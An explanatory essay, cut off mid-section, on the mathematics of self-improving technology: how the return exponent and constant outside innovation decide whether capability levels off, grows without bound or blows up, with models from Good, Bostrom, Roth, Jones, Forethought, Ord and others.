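# Self-improving technology with diminishing returns and constant outside innovation: saturation, unbounded growth or blow-up

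## The question and the growth equation behind it

Some technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and AI developers use AI systems to help write the code for new ones. The rate of improvement then depends on the level already reached, and a growth equation can describe how. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers use such equations to ask whether a self-improving technology will level off, go on improving for ever, or speed up so sharply that its level in the equation reaches infinity by a fixed date. The answer depends largely on how much each gain speeds up the next, and on how much improvement keeps coming from outside the technology itself.

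The best-known claim about self-improving technology comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

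The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because intelligence can rise with every new machine and still stay below a ceiling. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set out the argument premise by premise and found that it rests on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its maker, as Good required, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

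So Good's conclusion needs a growth law, a rule for how much extra speed each gain produces, and he did not state one. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had predicted an "explosive" development in science and defined the word in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a much stricter definition, on which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They object that such an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck. Good could accept the objection and keep his prediction, since a very large speed-up would satisfy his definition.

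The term "recursive self-improvement" has the same problem. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, points out that some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, and others only for feedback strong enough to drive faster-than-exponential growth. Yudkowsky (2013) posed the underlying quantitative question as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*: can reinvesting cognitive gains to produce further gains bring sustained returns?

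### How to read a rate equation

Take a savings account with £1,000 in it. The bank pays 1% interest each month and the owner deposits another £50. In the first month the balance grows by £10 of interest plus the £50 deposit. The general rule is:

growth per month = 50 + 0.01 × balance

This is a rate equation, which gives how fast any given balance is growing. To find the balance itself, you step forward in time. For example, £1,000 grows by £60 to £1,060, which then grows by £60.60 to £1,120.60. Early on, most of the growth comes from the deposit. At £5,000 the interest and the deposit contribute £50 each, and at £100,000 the deposit adds little compared with the £1,000 of interest.

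If the bank instead paid monthly interest equal to the square root of the balance, £10,000 would earn £100 and £40,000 would earn £200. Four times the money would earn only twice the interest, and the percentage return would drop from 1% to 0.5%. The saver would still earn more pounds each month than the month before. Another bank might raise its interest rate with the balance, paying 1% on £10,000, 2% on £20,000 and 4% on £40,000, so that doubling the balance quadruples the interest.

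### The equation for a self-improving technology

Put the level of a technology in place of the balance, and let time flow continuously instead of in monthly steps:

dC/dt = m + aC^p

C is capability, the level of the technology as a single number on some stated scale, and dC/dt is the speed at which C is rising at a given moment, in units of capability per year. External innovation, m, is the improvement that arrives from outside the loop at a constant rate, like the £50 deposit. The feedback term, aC^p, is the part of the speed that the technology's own capability produces. Its strength is a, and the return exponent, p, is the power to which C is raised. Ordinary interest has p = 1, the square-root bank has p = 1/2 and the reckless bank has p = 2. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from the same equation without m and writes r for the exponent.

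When p is below 1, the feedback term has diminishing returns in capability, so doubling C less than doubles its contribution to the speed. The table below uses m = 5, with a set in each row so that all rows have the same speed at C = 100. Brackets show the speed as a percentage of C.

| p | a | Speed at C = 100 | Speed at C = 400 | Speed at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 | 15 (15%) | 7.5 (1.9%) | 5.1 (0.05%) |
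| 1/2 | 1 | 15 (15%) | 25 (6.3%) | 105 (1.05%) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 15 (15%) | 45 (11.3%) | 1,005 (10.05%) |
| 2 | 0.001 | 15 (15%) | 165 (41.3%) | 100,005 (1,000%) |

Measuring the speed only at C = 100 would not distinguish these technologies. In the top row, greater capability hinders further improvement, but the speed stays above 5 because the outside supply continues.

The value of p depends on the scale used to measure C. Ord gives the example of chess, where the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

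Economists usually express the strength of a feedback loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one per cent change in one input causes, with other inputs held fixed. For a simple power, the elasticity equals the exponent, so with p = 1/2, one per cent more capability produces about half a per cent more feedback. Cunningham and colleagues look at the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the level already reached. If this elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology advances. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and above 1 it rises.

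They describe growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", which is easy to misread as a plateau, but only the percentage growth rate declines. In the table's row for p = 1/2, that rate falls from 15% to about 1% while the speed rises sevenfold.

Outside innovation makes the elasticity harder to interpret, because the elasticity of the total speed is p multiplied by the feedback term's share of that speed. At C = 100 in the table, feedback supplies two thirds of the speed, so a technology with p = 1.2 would show an elasticity of only 0.8. Someone measuring the total speed would conclude that the loop was too weak to accelerate. But feedback's share grows with capability, and the measured elasticity rises above 1 once that share passes five sixths.

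### Levelling off, growing for ever, blowing up

Three outcomes need exact definitions.

- Capability saturates if it approaches some finite level and never passes it. A technology that closes half the remaining distance to 200 every year gets to 199, and later to 199.9, but never to 201.
- Capability grows without bound if, for any level you name, there is a date by which it has passed that level. Higher levels may take far longer. Five units a year, for ever, is enough.
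- Capability blows up if there is a single fixed date before which it passes every level. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, does not blow up. Each doubling takes the same time, so only finitely many fit into any finite period. It can also be slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would need twenty. He contrasts this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Almost all of the growth comes at the very end, as is typical of a blow-up.

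Growth can also be super-exponential, with a percentage rate that keeps rising, and still never blow up. Ord gives the example of a technology that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the percentage rate rises forever, but both the rate and the level are finite in any given month. Rising percentages therefore don't imply a singularity. The equation dC/dt = m + aC^p can give the impression that they do, because it blows up for any p above 1 and so can't produce this milder kind of growth. Ord shows that this limitation comes from the choice of a power law, and that other equally legitimate equations allow super-exponential growth without blow-up.

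### What an infinite value in a model means

The most famous blow-up date in the literature has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a feedback equation to 24 estimates of world population spanning almost two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might raise the growth rate instead of lowering it. In the notation used here, their fitted equation has m = 0 and p of about 2.01. Its solution goes to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day in their title, Friday 13 November, was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

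The formula held for a few decades, until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. But it required the population to double ever faster: about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the middle of 2025 it gives roughly 130 billion people, while the actual population was a little over eight billion. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) suggests that the formula broke down because this kind of growth requires an ever shorter timescale, and the human lifespan limits how short that can get.

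Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from the 1960 paper's own discussion that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to bring the population under control before the date when his equation makes it infinite. People who model self-improving AI also typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before the blow-up date, as an effect too small to notice at the start comes to dominate. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite.

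Thorstad takes the population case as a warning that a period of sharp acceleration can end with a fairly modest total effect. Ord answers that a model can be useful over a limited range. An equation that fits for only a short time may still fit across an enormous range of capabilities, if the ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Chalmers similarly argues that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits those laws set.

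When a model predicts a blow-up, it is therefore useful to ask how far and how fast growth will run before factors outside the model limit it. In the case of von Foerster's formula, growth ran for about one more doubling, from three billion people in 1960 to nearly six billion in the late 1990s. Von Foerster could not have predicted this limit from his equation, because it came from facts about human beings that he had left out.

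### The short answer

Suppose the feedback term has diminishing returns in capability C, so that p is below 1, and outside innovation adds a fixed amount m of capability every year. Then capability neither saturates nor blows up. It eventually passes every level because it gains at least m units a year. It does not reach infinity by a fixed date because C^p is smaller than C once C is above 1, so the technology grows more slowly than a savings account with ordinary interest and a regular deposit, whose balance is finite at every date.

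Changing either assumption can change the outcome. With p above 1, the equation blows up. If the technology also incurs losses that grow as it advances, capability can level off even though the outside supply never stops. If that supply dwindles, growth no longer has a minimum speed, and whether it continues depends on the feedback term alone.

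## Diminishing returns: several meanings, and how strong each must be

Set m = 0 for the moment, so that the feedback term does all the work. The equation dC/dt = aC^p then has an exact solution. For any p except 1,

C^(1−p) = C₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)at

where C₀ is capability at the start and t is the time since then. When p is below 1, the right-hand side climbs in a straight line for ever, and C climbs with it. When p is above 1, the power 1 − p is negative, so the left-hand side shrinks as C grows. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero on a definite date, at which C is infinite. At p = 1 the formula is useless, since both sides equal 1, and the solution is the exponential C = C₀e^(at).

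The technologies in the next table all start at C = 100 with a speed of 10 units a year. Apart from the new row for p = 0, they are the ones from the previous section with the outside supply removed.

| p | Capability after t years | Kind of growth | Years to reach 200 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(10,000 + 2,000t) | square root of time | 15 | 495 | 49,995 |
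| 0 | 100 + 10t | linear | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 1/2 | (10 + t/2)² | quadratic | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| 1 | 100e^(0.1t) | exponential | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,000/(10 − t) | blow-up at t = 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |

All five technologies double within 15 years. They then separate quickly, and the one with p = −1 is still below 175 when the one with p = 2 blows up.

Capability doesn't level off in any of the rows. Diminishing returns to capability lengthen the time between one level and the next, but capability still reaches every level in finite time, because C^p can become very small but never zero. Ord includes the extreme case of p = −999, in which capability grows like t^0.001. This growth has no upper limit, but each doubling takes about 10^301 times as long as all the time before it, so nobody living through it could distinguish it from a plateau.

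Ord also points out that this is a by-product of the power law, and that more flexible equations can easily level off. Chalmers's machines, whose gains fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, illustrate what levelling off requires. If each generation lasts equally long, halving the percentage gain after a 10% rise in intelligence corresponds to a p of about −6. Halving it again after a further 5% rise corresponds to about −13, and p keeps falling from there. No fixed value of p makes capability saturate, because the speed has to drop to zero at some finite level, which requires a ceiling or a loss that the term aC^p does not contain.

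### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Most people who write about self-improving AI start from something more concrete than p, such as the difficulty of finding new ideas. You have to convert that into p to find out what kind of growth follows.

In Bostrom's account, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of his book, describes optimisation power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as the system's resistance to that effort. Returns diminish, in this sense, when each further unit of intelligence requires more effort than the last.

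Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, worked through the algebra. Write I for the system's intelligence. At first human researchers supply most of the effort, but if the system keeps improving, its own contribution eventually dwarfs theirs. Measure intelligence and effort in the same units, and the equation becomes:

dI/dt = aI / recalcitrance

Suppose that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and take a = 1. A system at level 100 puts in 100 units of effort a year and needs 100 units to raise its intelligence by one. A system at level 1,000 puts in ten times the effort but also needs ten times as much for each gain. Both gain one unit of intelligence a year, so growth is linear. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = aI², whose solution blows up.

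More generally, if recalcitrance grows as I^q, then p = 1 − q. Any positive q puts p below 1, so a blow-up is possible only if improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Hoffman's list of outcomes stops at p = 0, but recalcitrance could also rise faster than intelligence. If it rises as I², then p = −1 and intelligence grows like the square root of time.

Bostrom's reason for considering falling recalcitrance was a scenario in which a fixed team of researchers, on a constant budget, doubles a system's capability at regular intervals. The team's effort stays the same while the absolute gains grow, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. When the system takes over the team's work, p becomes 2.

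Bostrom's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But chip makers' effort was not fixed. As Bostrom himself mentioned, they put more and more resources into each new generation. Hoffman adds that in a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs, production took less time to double than costs took to halve. This is consistent with growing effort driving the progress, and Hoffman considers the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

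### Roth's model: returns to accumulated research

The computer scientist Aaron Roth instead put the diminishing returns in the step from accumulated research to intelligence. In his toy model, a system does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, I, which in turn depends on the total research it has done so far, R. That is, dR/dt = I, and I = R^b for some exponent b. If b is below 1, each further unit of research adds less intelligence than the one before. With b = 1/2, for instance, doubling the intelligence takes four times the research.

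To find p, work out how fast I rises:

dI/dt = bR^(b−1) × dR/dt = bR^(b−1) × R^b = bR^(2b−1)

Since R = I^(1/b), this is the same as

dI/dt = bI^(2 − 1/b)

and so p = 2 − 1/b. For b = 1/2 this gives p = 0, so intelligence grows linearly. For b = 2/3 it gives p = 1/2 and quadratic growth, and for b = 1/3 it gives p = −1 and growth like the square root of time. Growth is exponential only at b = 1. Roth concluded that the story of an exponential intelligence explosion depends on the design of intelligence being one of those rare tasks without diminishing returns to effort, which he thought unlikely.

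He also tried making intelligence the logarithm of accumulated research, which makes returns diminish more sharply than any power does. Intelligence keeps rising, but it is still below 17 after a million units of time and passes 30 only after roughly 370 billion.

The exponents b and p are easy to confuse because both are below 1 when returns diminish, but they are equal only at 1. Even a moderate-sounding b of 1/2 is enough to remove all acceleration from I.

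The accumulated research still accelerates, though. It follows dR/dt = R^b, so it grows quadratically when b = 1/2. You could reasonably treat R as the system's capability, since a system that knows more can do more, and then p would equal b. The same system therefore improves at a constant rate on one scale and accelerates on the other.

This ambiguity does limited damage. Raising a scale to a positive power s divides the gap 1 − p by s. This can change the gap's size a lot but not its sign, so p stays on the same side of 1. Taking logarithms has a larger effect, since it turns exponential growth into linear growth. But Ord shows that even a logarithm preserves a blow-up, because when a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

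### Christiano's replies

Roth treated b = 1, where twice the research gives twice the intelligence, as the case without diminishing returns. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to this baseline, arguing that breakthroughs often bring percentage gains. He said a clever trick is more likely to make a system 10% more efficient than to add a fixed unit of efficiency, and in that case a constant amount of extra effort can double efficiency repeatedly. In semiconductors, his example, output and research spending had both grown exponentially, but spending had grown much more slowly, which puts b above 1 in Roth's terms.

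Roth agreed that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply what is already there, but he could have conceded faster-than-linear feedback. If every unit of research raises I by the same percentage, then dI/dt is proportional to I × dR/dt. Since dR/dt = I, dI/dt is proportional to I² (p = 2), which gives the same blow-up that Bostrom got from his fixed team. This is a strong assumption, because it requires the hundredth 10% improvement to be no harder to find than the first.

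Christiano also doubted that many people who worry about AI expect exponential growth. He thought it much more common to expect something faster, and he agreed with Roth that exponential growth is a knife-edge case, since it requires p to be exactly 1. Growth is polynomial if p is lower and blows up if p is higher.

Whether p is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters less over a limited range. If C again starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 units a year, it reaches 10,000 after 58 years with p = 0.9, 46 years with p = 1 and 37 years with p = 1.1. Only the technology with p = 1.1 ever blows up, in year 100, but someone who saw only the first hundredfold improvement would find it hard to tell the three apart.

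### Jones's equation: ideas that get harder to find

An equation from the economics of growth allows for ideas that get harder to find while still letting the technology improve by percentages. It comes from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who was writing about whole economies. Many models at the time implied that growth rates should rise with the scale of research, and the record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is:

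dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort at a given time. It is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which is called the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the output of new ideas by only about 52%.

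The fishing-out effect, β, is how fast new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed staff keeps up the same percentage growth for ever. If β is between 0 and 1, their absolute gains still increase but their percentage gains shrink. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Jones (2004) uses a later and slightly simpler version of the equation in *Growth and Ideas*. He compares the case where absolute gains shrink to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. He calls the opposite case, in which earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, "standing on shoulders".

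With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β. The technology grows without bound, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. To hold that rate steady, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of the technology. This ratio is the returns to research. If it is 1/2, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year can sustain technological growth of 2% a year. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

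Now let AI systems do the research. Take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI performance. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. So if H is the amount of computing power, and it stays fixed, the research workforce is L = HA. Put that into the equation:

dA/dt = δ(HA)^λ A^(1−β) = δH^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The return exponent is now p = 1 + λ − β. Fishing-out still subtracts β, but the workforce grows along with the technology, which adds λ. If λ is greater than β, the solution blows up, even though ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With a fixed human workforce, the same β would rule out even exponential growth.

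Ord traces this move back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who both modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. He thinks "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" describes the result better than "intelligence explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since real AI researchers could also work on becoming cleverer. But the model assumes that AI supplies all the research labour, which makes the loop stronger than it would be if humans still did part of the work.

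### Two quantities called r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach the same threshold by counting papers. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then 18) while the workforce only doubles, the doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes just 50% more papers than the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over one month, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Progress gets harder in both cases, but the doublings slow down if the work needed for each one grows by more than a factor of two, and speed up if it grows by less.

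Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the first example r is about 0.63, and in the second about 1.7. Growth speeds up without limit if r is above 1.

To compare this with Jones's equation, write software as cumulative research to the power r and differentiate. The result is his equation with λ = 1 and β = 1/r, so r is λ/β. Ord uses the same letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p. The two quantities are both 1 when λ equals β, and both above 1 when λ is larger, but otherwise they can be far apart:

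| λ | β | p (Ord's r) | λ/β (Forethought's r) | Growth when AI does all the research on fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | blow-up |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | blow-up |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 | without bound, like t^3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.33 | without bound, like t^0.83 |

In Roth's model, b is the number of doublings of intelligence per doubling of accumulated research, the same quantity as Forethought's r. Roth thought it very likely to be below 1, while Forethought's estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Much of the disagreement between Roth and people who expect an explosion is therefore about the value of b.

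Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought works out a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

All of this assumes that each doubling of research produces the same number of doublings of the technology. Forethought supports this assumption by arguing that people tend to find the easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some proportion. The costs of transistors and solar panels have also fallen along a similar curve for decades, although the input in those cases was cumulative production, with research spending growing alongside it. Eth and Davidson describe most of this evidence as speculative or indirect, and expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits.

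### Returns to the whole loop

Diminishing returns to each input can also coexist with increasing returns to all of them together. In another of Hoffman's models, an AI's intelligence depends on its software and hardware, and the AI divides its effort between improving its own algorithms and earning money to buy computers at a fixed price. If each input has an exponent of 0.6, doubling either one alone raises intelligence by about 52%, but doubling both raises it by about 130%. Since the AI's own work supplies both inputs, the loop blows up. Hoffman's condition for this is that the two exponents sum to more than 1.

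When the question is whether a self-improving technology levels off, keeps growing or blows up, "diminishing returns" has to mean that p is below 1 for the whole loop, counting every way capability contributes to its own growth. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, which is not enough by itself. When AI does all the research on fixed computing power, β has to be greater than λ for p to be below 1.

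## Adding outside innovation at a constant rate

Most technologies also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with their own level. Chip makers, for example, benefit from advances in chemistry and optics as well as from the computers they use for design. If such improvements arrive at a constant rate m, the full equation applies again:

dC/dt = m + aC^p

### Why capability neither levels off nor blows up

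Capability can't plateau if m is above zero and the feedback term is never negative. The speed then never drops below m, so after t years capability is at least C₀ + mt. With m = 5 and a start from zero, capability reaches 1,000 within 200 years even if feedback adds nothing. The lower bound holds for any p, but it assumes that the technology suffers no losses as it advances.

Ruling out a blow-up takes a comparison. For p between 0 and 1, the graph of C^p is concave, which means that it bends downwards and lies on or below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at C = 1 gives

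C^p ≤ (1 − p) + pC

and therefore

dC/dt ≤ m + a(1 − p) + apC

The right-hand side is the growth rate of a savings account with a yearly deposit of m + a(1 − p) and an interest rate of ap. If the account starts with a balance of C₀, capability can never exceed the balance. To do so, it would first have to equal the balance and then grow faster than an account of the same size, which the inequality rules out. The balance is finite at every date, so capability is too.

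This proves that growth is at most exponential. For p below 1 it is slower, because a tangent drawn at a higher level has a gentler slope. With a = 1 and p = 1/2, the tangent at C = 1 corresponds to interest of 50% a year, and the tangent at C = 10,000 to only 0.5%. Moving the tangent up brings the interest rate as close to zero as you like, but requires a larger deposit. Capability therefore eventually falls behind every exponential, however slow.

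When p is below 0, feedback shrinks as capability rises, so the speed never exceeds its starting value of m + aC₀^p and growth is at most linear. The feedback term isn't concave in this case, but this bound doesn't need a tangent. In general, blow-up is impossible if the feedback term stays below some straight line.

The strength of a real feedback loop, a, would probably drift over the years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that with p at or below 1, there is still no blow-up as long as a stays below some fixed bound. But the bound has to hold at every level of capability. If a rises along with C, the loop's actual return exponent is higher than p.

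### How much difference the outside supply makes

If a = m = 1, C₀ = 1 and time is in years, the technology initially improves at 2 units a year for any value of p. Half of this improvement comes from outside innovation and half from feedback.

For most values of p there is no neat formula for capability at a given date, but you can work out the date at which it reaches a given level. Ord uses the fact that each small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed at that level. Adding up these times for p = 1/2 gives

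t = 2(√C − 1) − 2 ln((1 + √C)/2)

The first term is the time feedback alone would take, and the second is the time the outside supply saves. The table gives results for several values of p. Without feedback, capability would reach 100 after 99 years and 10,000 after 9,999 years.

| p | Years to reach 100 | The same without m | Years to reach 10,000 | The same without m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95 | 5,000 | 9,990 | 50 million |
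| 0 | 49.5 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| 1/2 | 14.6 | 18 | 190 | 198 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.99 | 0.7853 | 0.9999 |

With p = −1, nearly all the growth comes from the outside supply. The speed falls towards m, and by the time capability reaches 10,000, feedback has contributed only about 8.5 units. That contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically. With p = −2, feedback adds less than 0.8 of a unit in total, however long growth continues. At p = 0, feedback is a second constant supply, so capability rises in a straight line at speed m + a.

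For p between 0 and 1, feedback eventually produces most of the growth. With p = 1/2, the outside supply saves 3.4 of the 18 years that feedback alone would take to reach 100, 7.8 of the 198 years to reach 10,000, and 12.4 of the 1,998 years to reach a million. The saving keeps growing, but it becomes a smaller share of the total time. If p is above 1/2, the number of years saved approaches a limit, about 2.4 years at p = 2/3.

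At p = 1 there is an exact solution:

C = (C₀ + m/a)e^(at) − m/a

In the long run, a constant outside supply has the same effect as a head start of m/a. For the saver who deposits £50 a month and earns 1% a month, m/a is £5,000, so the endless deposits have the same long-run effect as an extra £5,000 in the account on the first day. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that adding a constant to the equations also generally leaves growth exponential in models of a whole economy, where many industries supply one another.

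### The crossover level

Feedback and outside innovation contribute equally when m = aC^p, which happens at the crossover level:

C* = (m/a)^(1/p)

If p is positive, outside innovation supplies most of the speed below C*, and feedback supplies most of it above. If p is negative, it is the other way round.

The crossover level is very sensitive to p. If m is ten times a, the crossover is at C = 10 for p = 1, at 100 for p = 1/2 and at ten billion for p = 0.1. With a = 1, m = 10 and p = 0.1, a millionfold rise in capability from C = 1 increases the speed only from 11 to about 14 units a year. Feedback will eventually exceed outside innovation, but until then the technology grows almost linearly, and that period could easily cover its whole history.

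Bostrom also uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a useful technology far below that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvements arrive only about 1.0005 times as fast. To get near crossover, Google would need products that helped with almost everything its employees do, so that a 10% improvement in the products made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

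People who model self-improvement often leave out the outside contribution once the system is past crossover, as Hoffman does in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. In the equation dC/dt = m + aC^p, this shortcut is safe only if p is positive. At p = −1, it would replace linear growth with growth like the square root of time, raising the time in the table from 95 years to 5,000. Hoffman could use it even with steeply rising recalcitrance because recalcitrance in that model also slows the outside team, whereas a constant m is unaffected by the level of the technology.

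### Above p = 1, an earlier blow-up

With p above 1, feedback alone is enough for a blow-up, and outside innovation brings the date forward. Jafari and colleagues give a latest possible date for any technology that grows at least as fast as aC^p:

T = C₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

If m = 0, the blow-up comes at exactly time T, which is one year when a = C₀ = 1 and p = 2. Adding an outside supply of m = 1 changes the solution to C = tan(t + π/4), which goes to infinity after π/4 years, or about 0.79 years.

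The effect is greatest for a technology that starts from nothing. With C₀ = 0, p = 2 and no outside supply, C stays at zero because there is no capability to produce feedback. With m = 1, it blows up after π/2, or about 1.57, years. Ord observes that adding a small constant to a growth equation doesn't usually change the kind of growth that results, unless the constant makes the speed zero or negative somewhere. Here the speed was zero at the start, and the constant makes it positive.

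Even a small supply of outside innovation is enough to cause a blow-up. Starting from zero with p = 2, the blow-up comes after π/(2√(am)) years, so cutting m to a hundredth of its value makes the wait only ten times as long. This is because outside innovation only has to raise the technology to the crossover, and a smaller m also lowers the crossover.

Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI research behaves similarly. As Sandberg describes it, C is the effective size of the computer science community, with AI systems counted alongside a constant number of humans. The community grows as people spend a constant amount of money, R, on AI each year. Computing power per dollar improves too, at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Setting C and computing power per dollar to 1 at the start, the two relationships combine into

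dC/dt = R + A(C² − 1)/2

where A is about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years at first. This is the equation with p = 2, a = A/2 and m = R − A/2.

Sandberg reports a blow-up after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. The exact solution gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. At R = 0.01 the constant term is negative, about −0.077, but the initial feedback of 0.087 outweighs it, so the community still grows.

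In *Superintelligence 6*, a project with outside help takes longer to blow up than one that provides all its own inputs. Both projects start at the same speed, so the one with more outside help has weaker feedback, which explains the apparent contradiction with the results above. The same thing happens with p = 2 and C₀ = 1 if you fix the starting speed at 2 units a year. The blow-up occurs after 0.5 years when all of that speed comes from feedback (a = 2, m = 0) and after 0.79 years when half of it comes from outside (a = m = 1).

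Adding outside help to a given loop therefore makes a blow-up come sooner. But an observer usually knows a technology's current speed but not the strength of the loop. If they learn that more of that speed comes from outside than they had thought, they should expect any blow-up to come later.

### How late the feedback can show

Before the crossover, a technology heading for a blow-up can look like one that is improving at a steady pace. Moravec's model, also in Sandberg's survey, is a good illustration. Moravec assumed that computer performance grows exponentially with the amount of knowledge, X, and that human researchers without help add knowledge at a constant rate. Together these assumptions produce an ordinary Moore's law, with performance doubling at regular intervals. He then let computers contribute to research in proportion to their performance:

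dX/dt = 1 + e^X

Here the feedback term is an exponential, which eventually grows faster than any power of X, and X goes to infinity at a fixed date. Ten original doubling times before that date, the computers add 0.1% to the rate at which humans produce knowledge, and five doubling times before it, they add about 3%. They match the human contribution exactly one doubling time before the blow-up.

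In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) models an abrupt switch from human to machine effort. Human engineers of constant ability improve AI until it reaches their level, and then AI takes over the engineering. In a purely illustrative calculation, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. It reaches the human level after about 10 years, and the blow-up follows about 2.2 years later.

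The sudden handover delays the blow-up, because AI contributes nothing to its own improvement before it matches the engineers, and the engineers contribute nothing afterwards. If both contribute throughout, Kendiukhov's assumptions lead to Moravec's equation in different units. AI then reaches the human level after 8.5 years and blows up after 10. With the sudden handover, it would only reach the human level at about 10 years. Kendiukhov allows that the faster growth might begin before AI reaches the human level, since humans and AI working together can outperform either alone.

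### Feedback that fades as capability rises

A power law with a fixed p assumes that returns diminish in the same way at every level. A loop could instead work well at first and then lose its force. One way to describe this is to replace aC^p with

aC/(1 + C/K)

where K is the level around which the fading sets in. When C is far below K, the divisor is close to 1 and the feedback is roughly aC, as in exponential growth. When C is far above K, the feedback approaches aK and can't exceed it. Capability then rises in a nearly straight line, with a slope of m + aK.

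Feedback can also fade away altogether, as it does if the term is

aCe^(−C/K)

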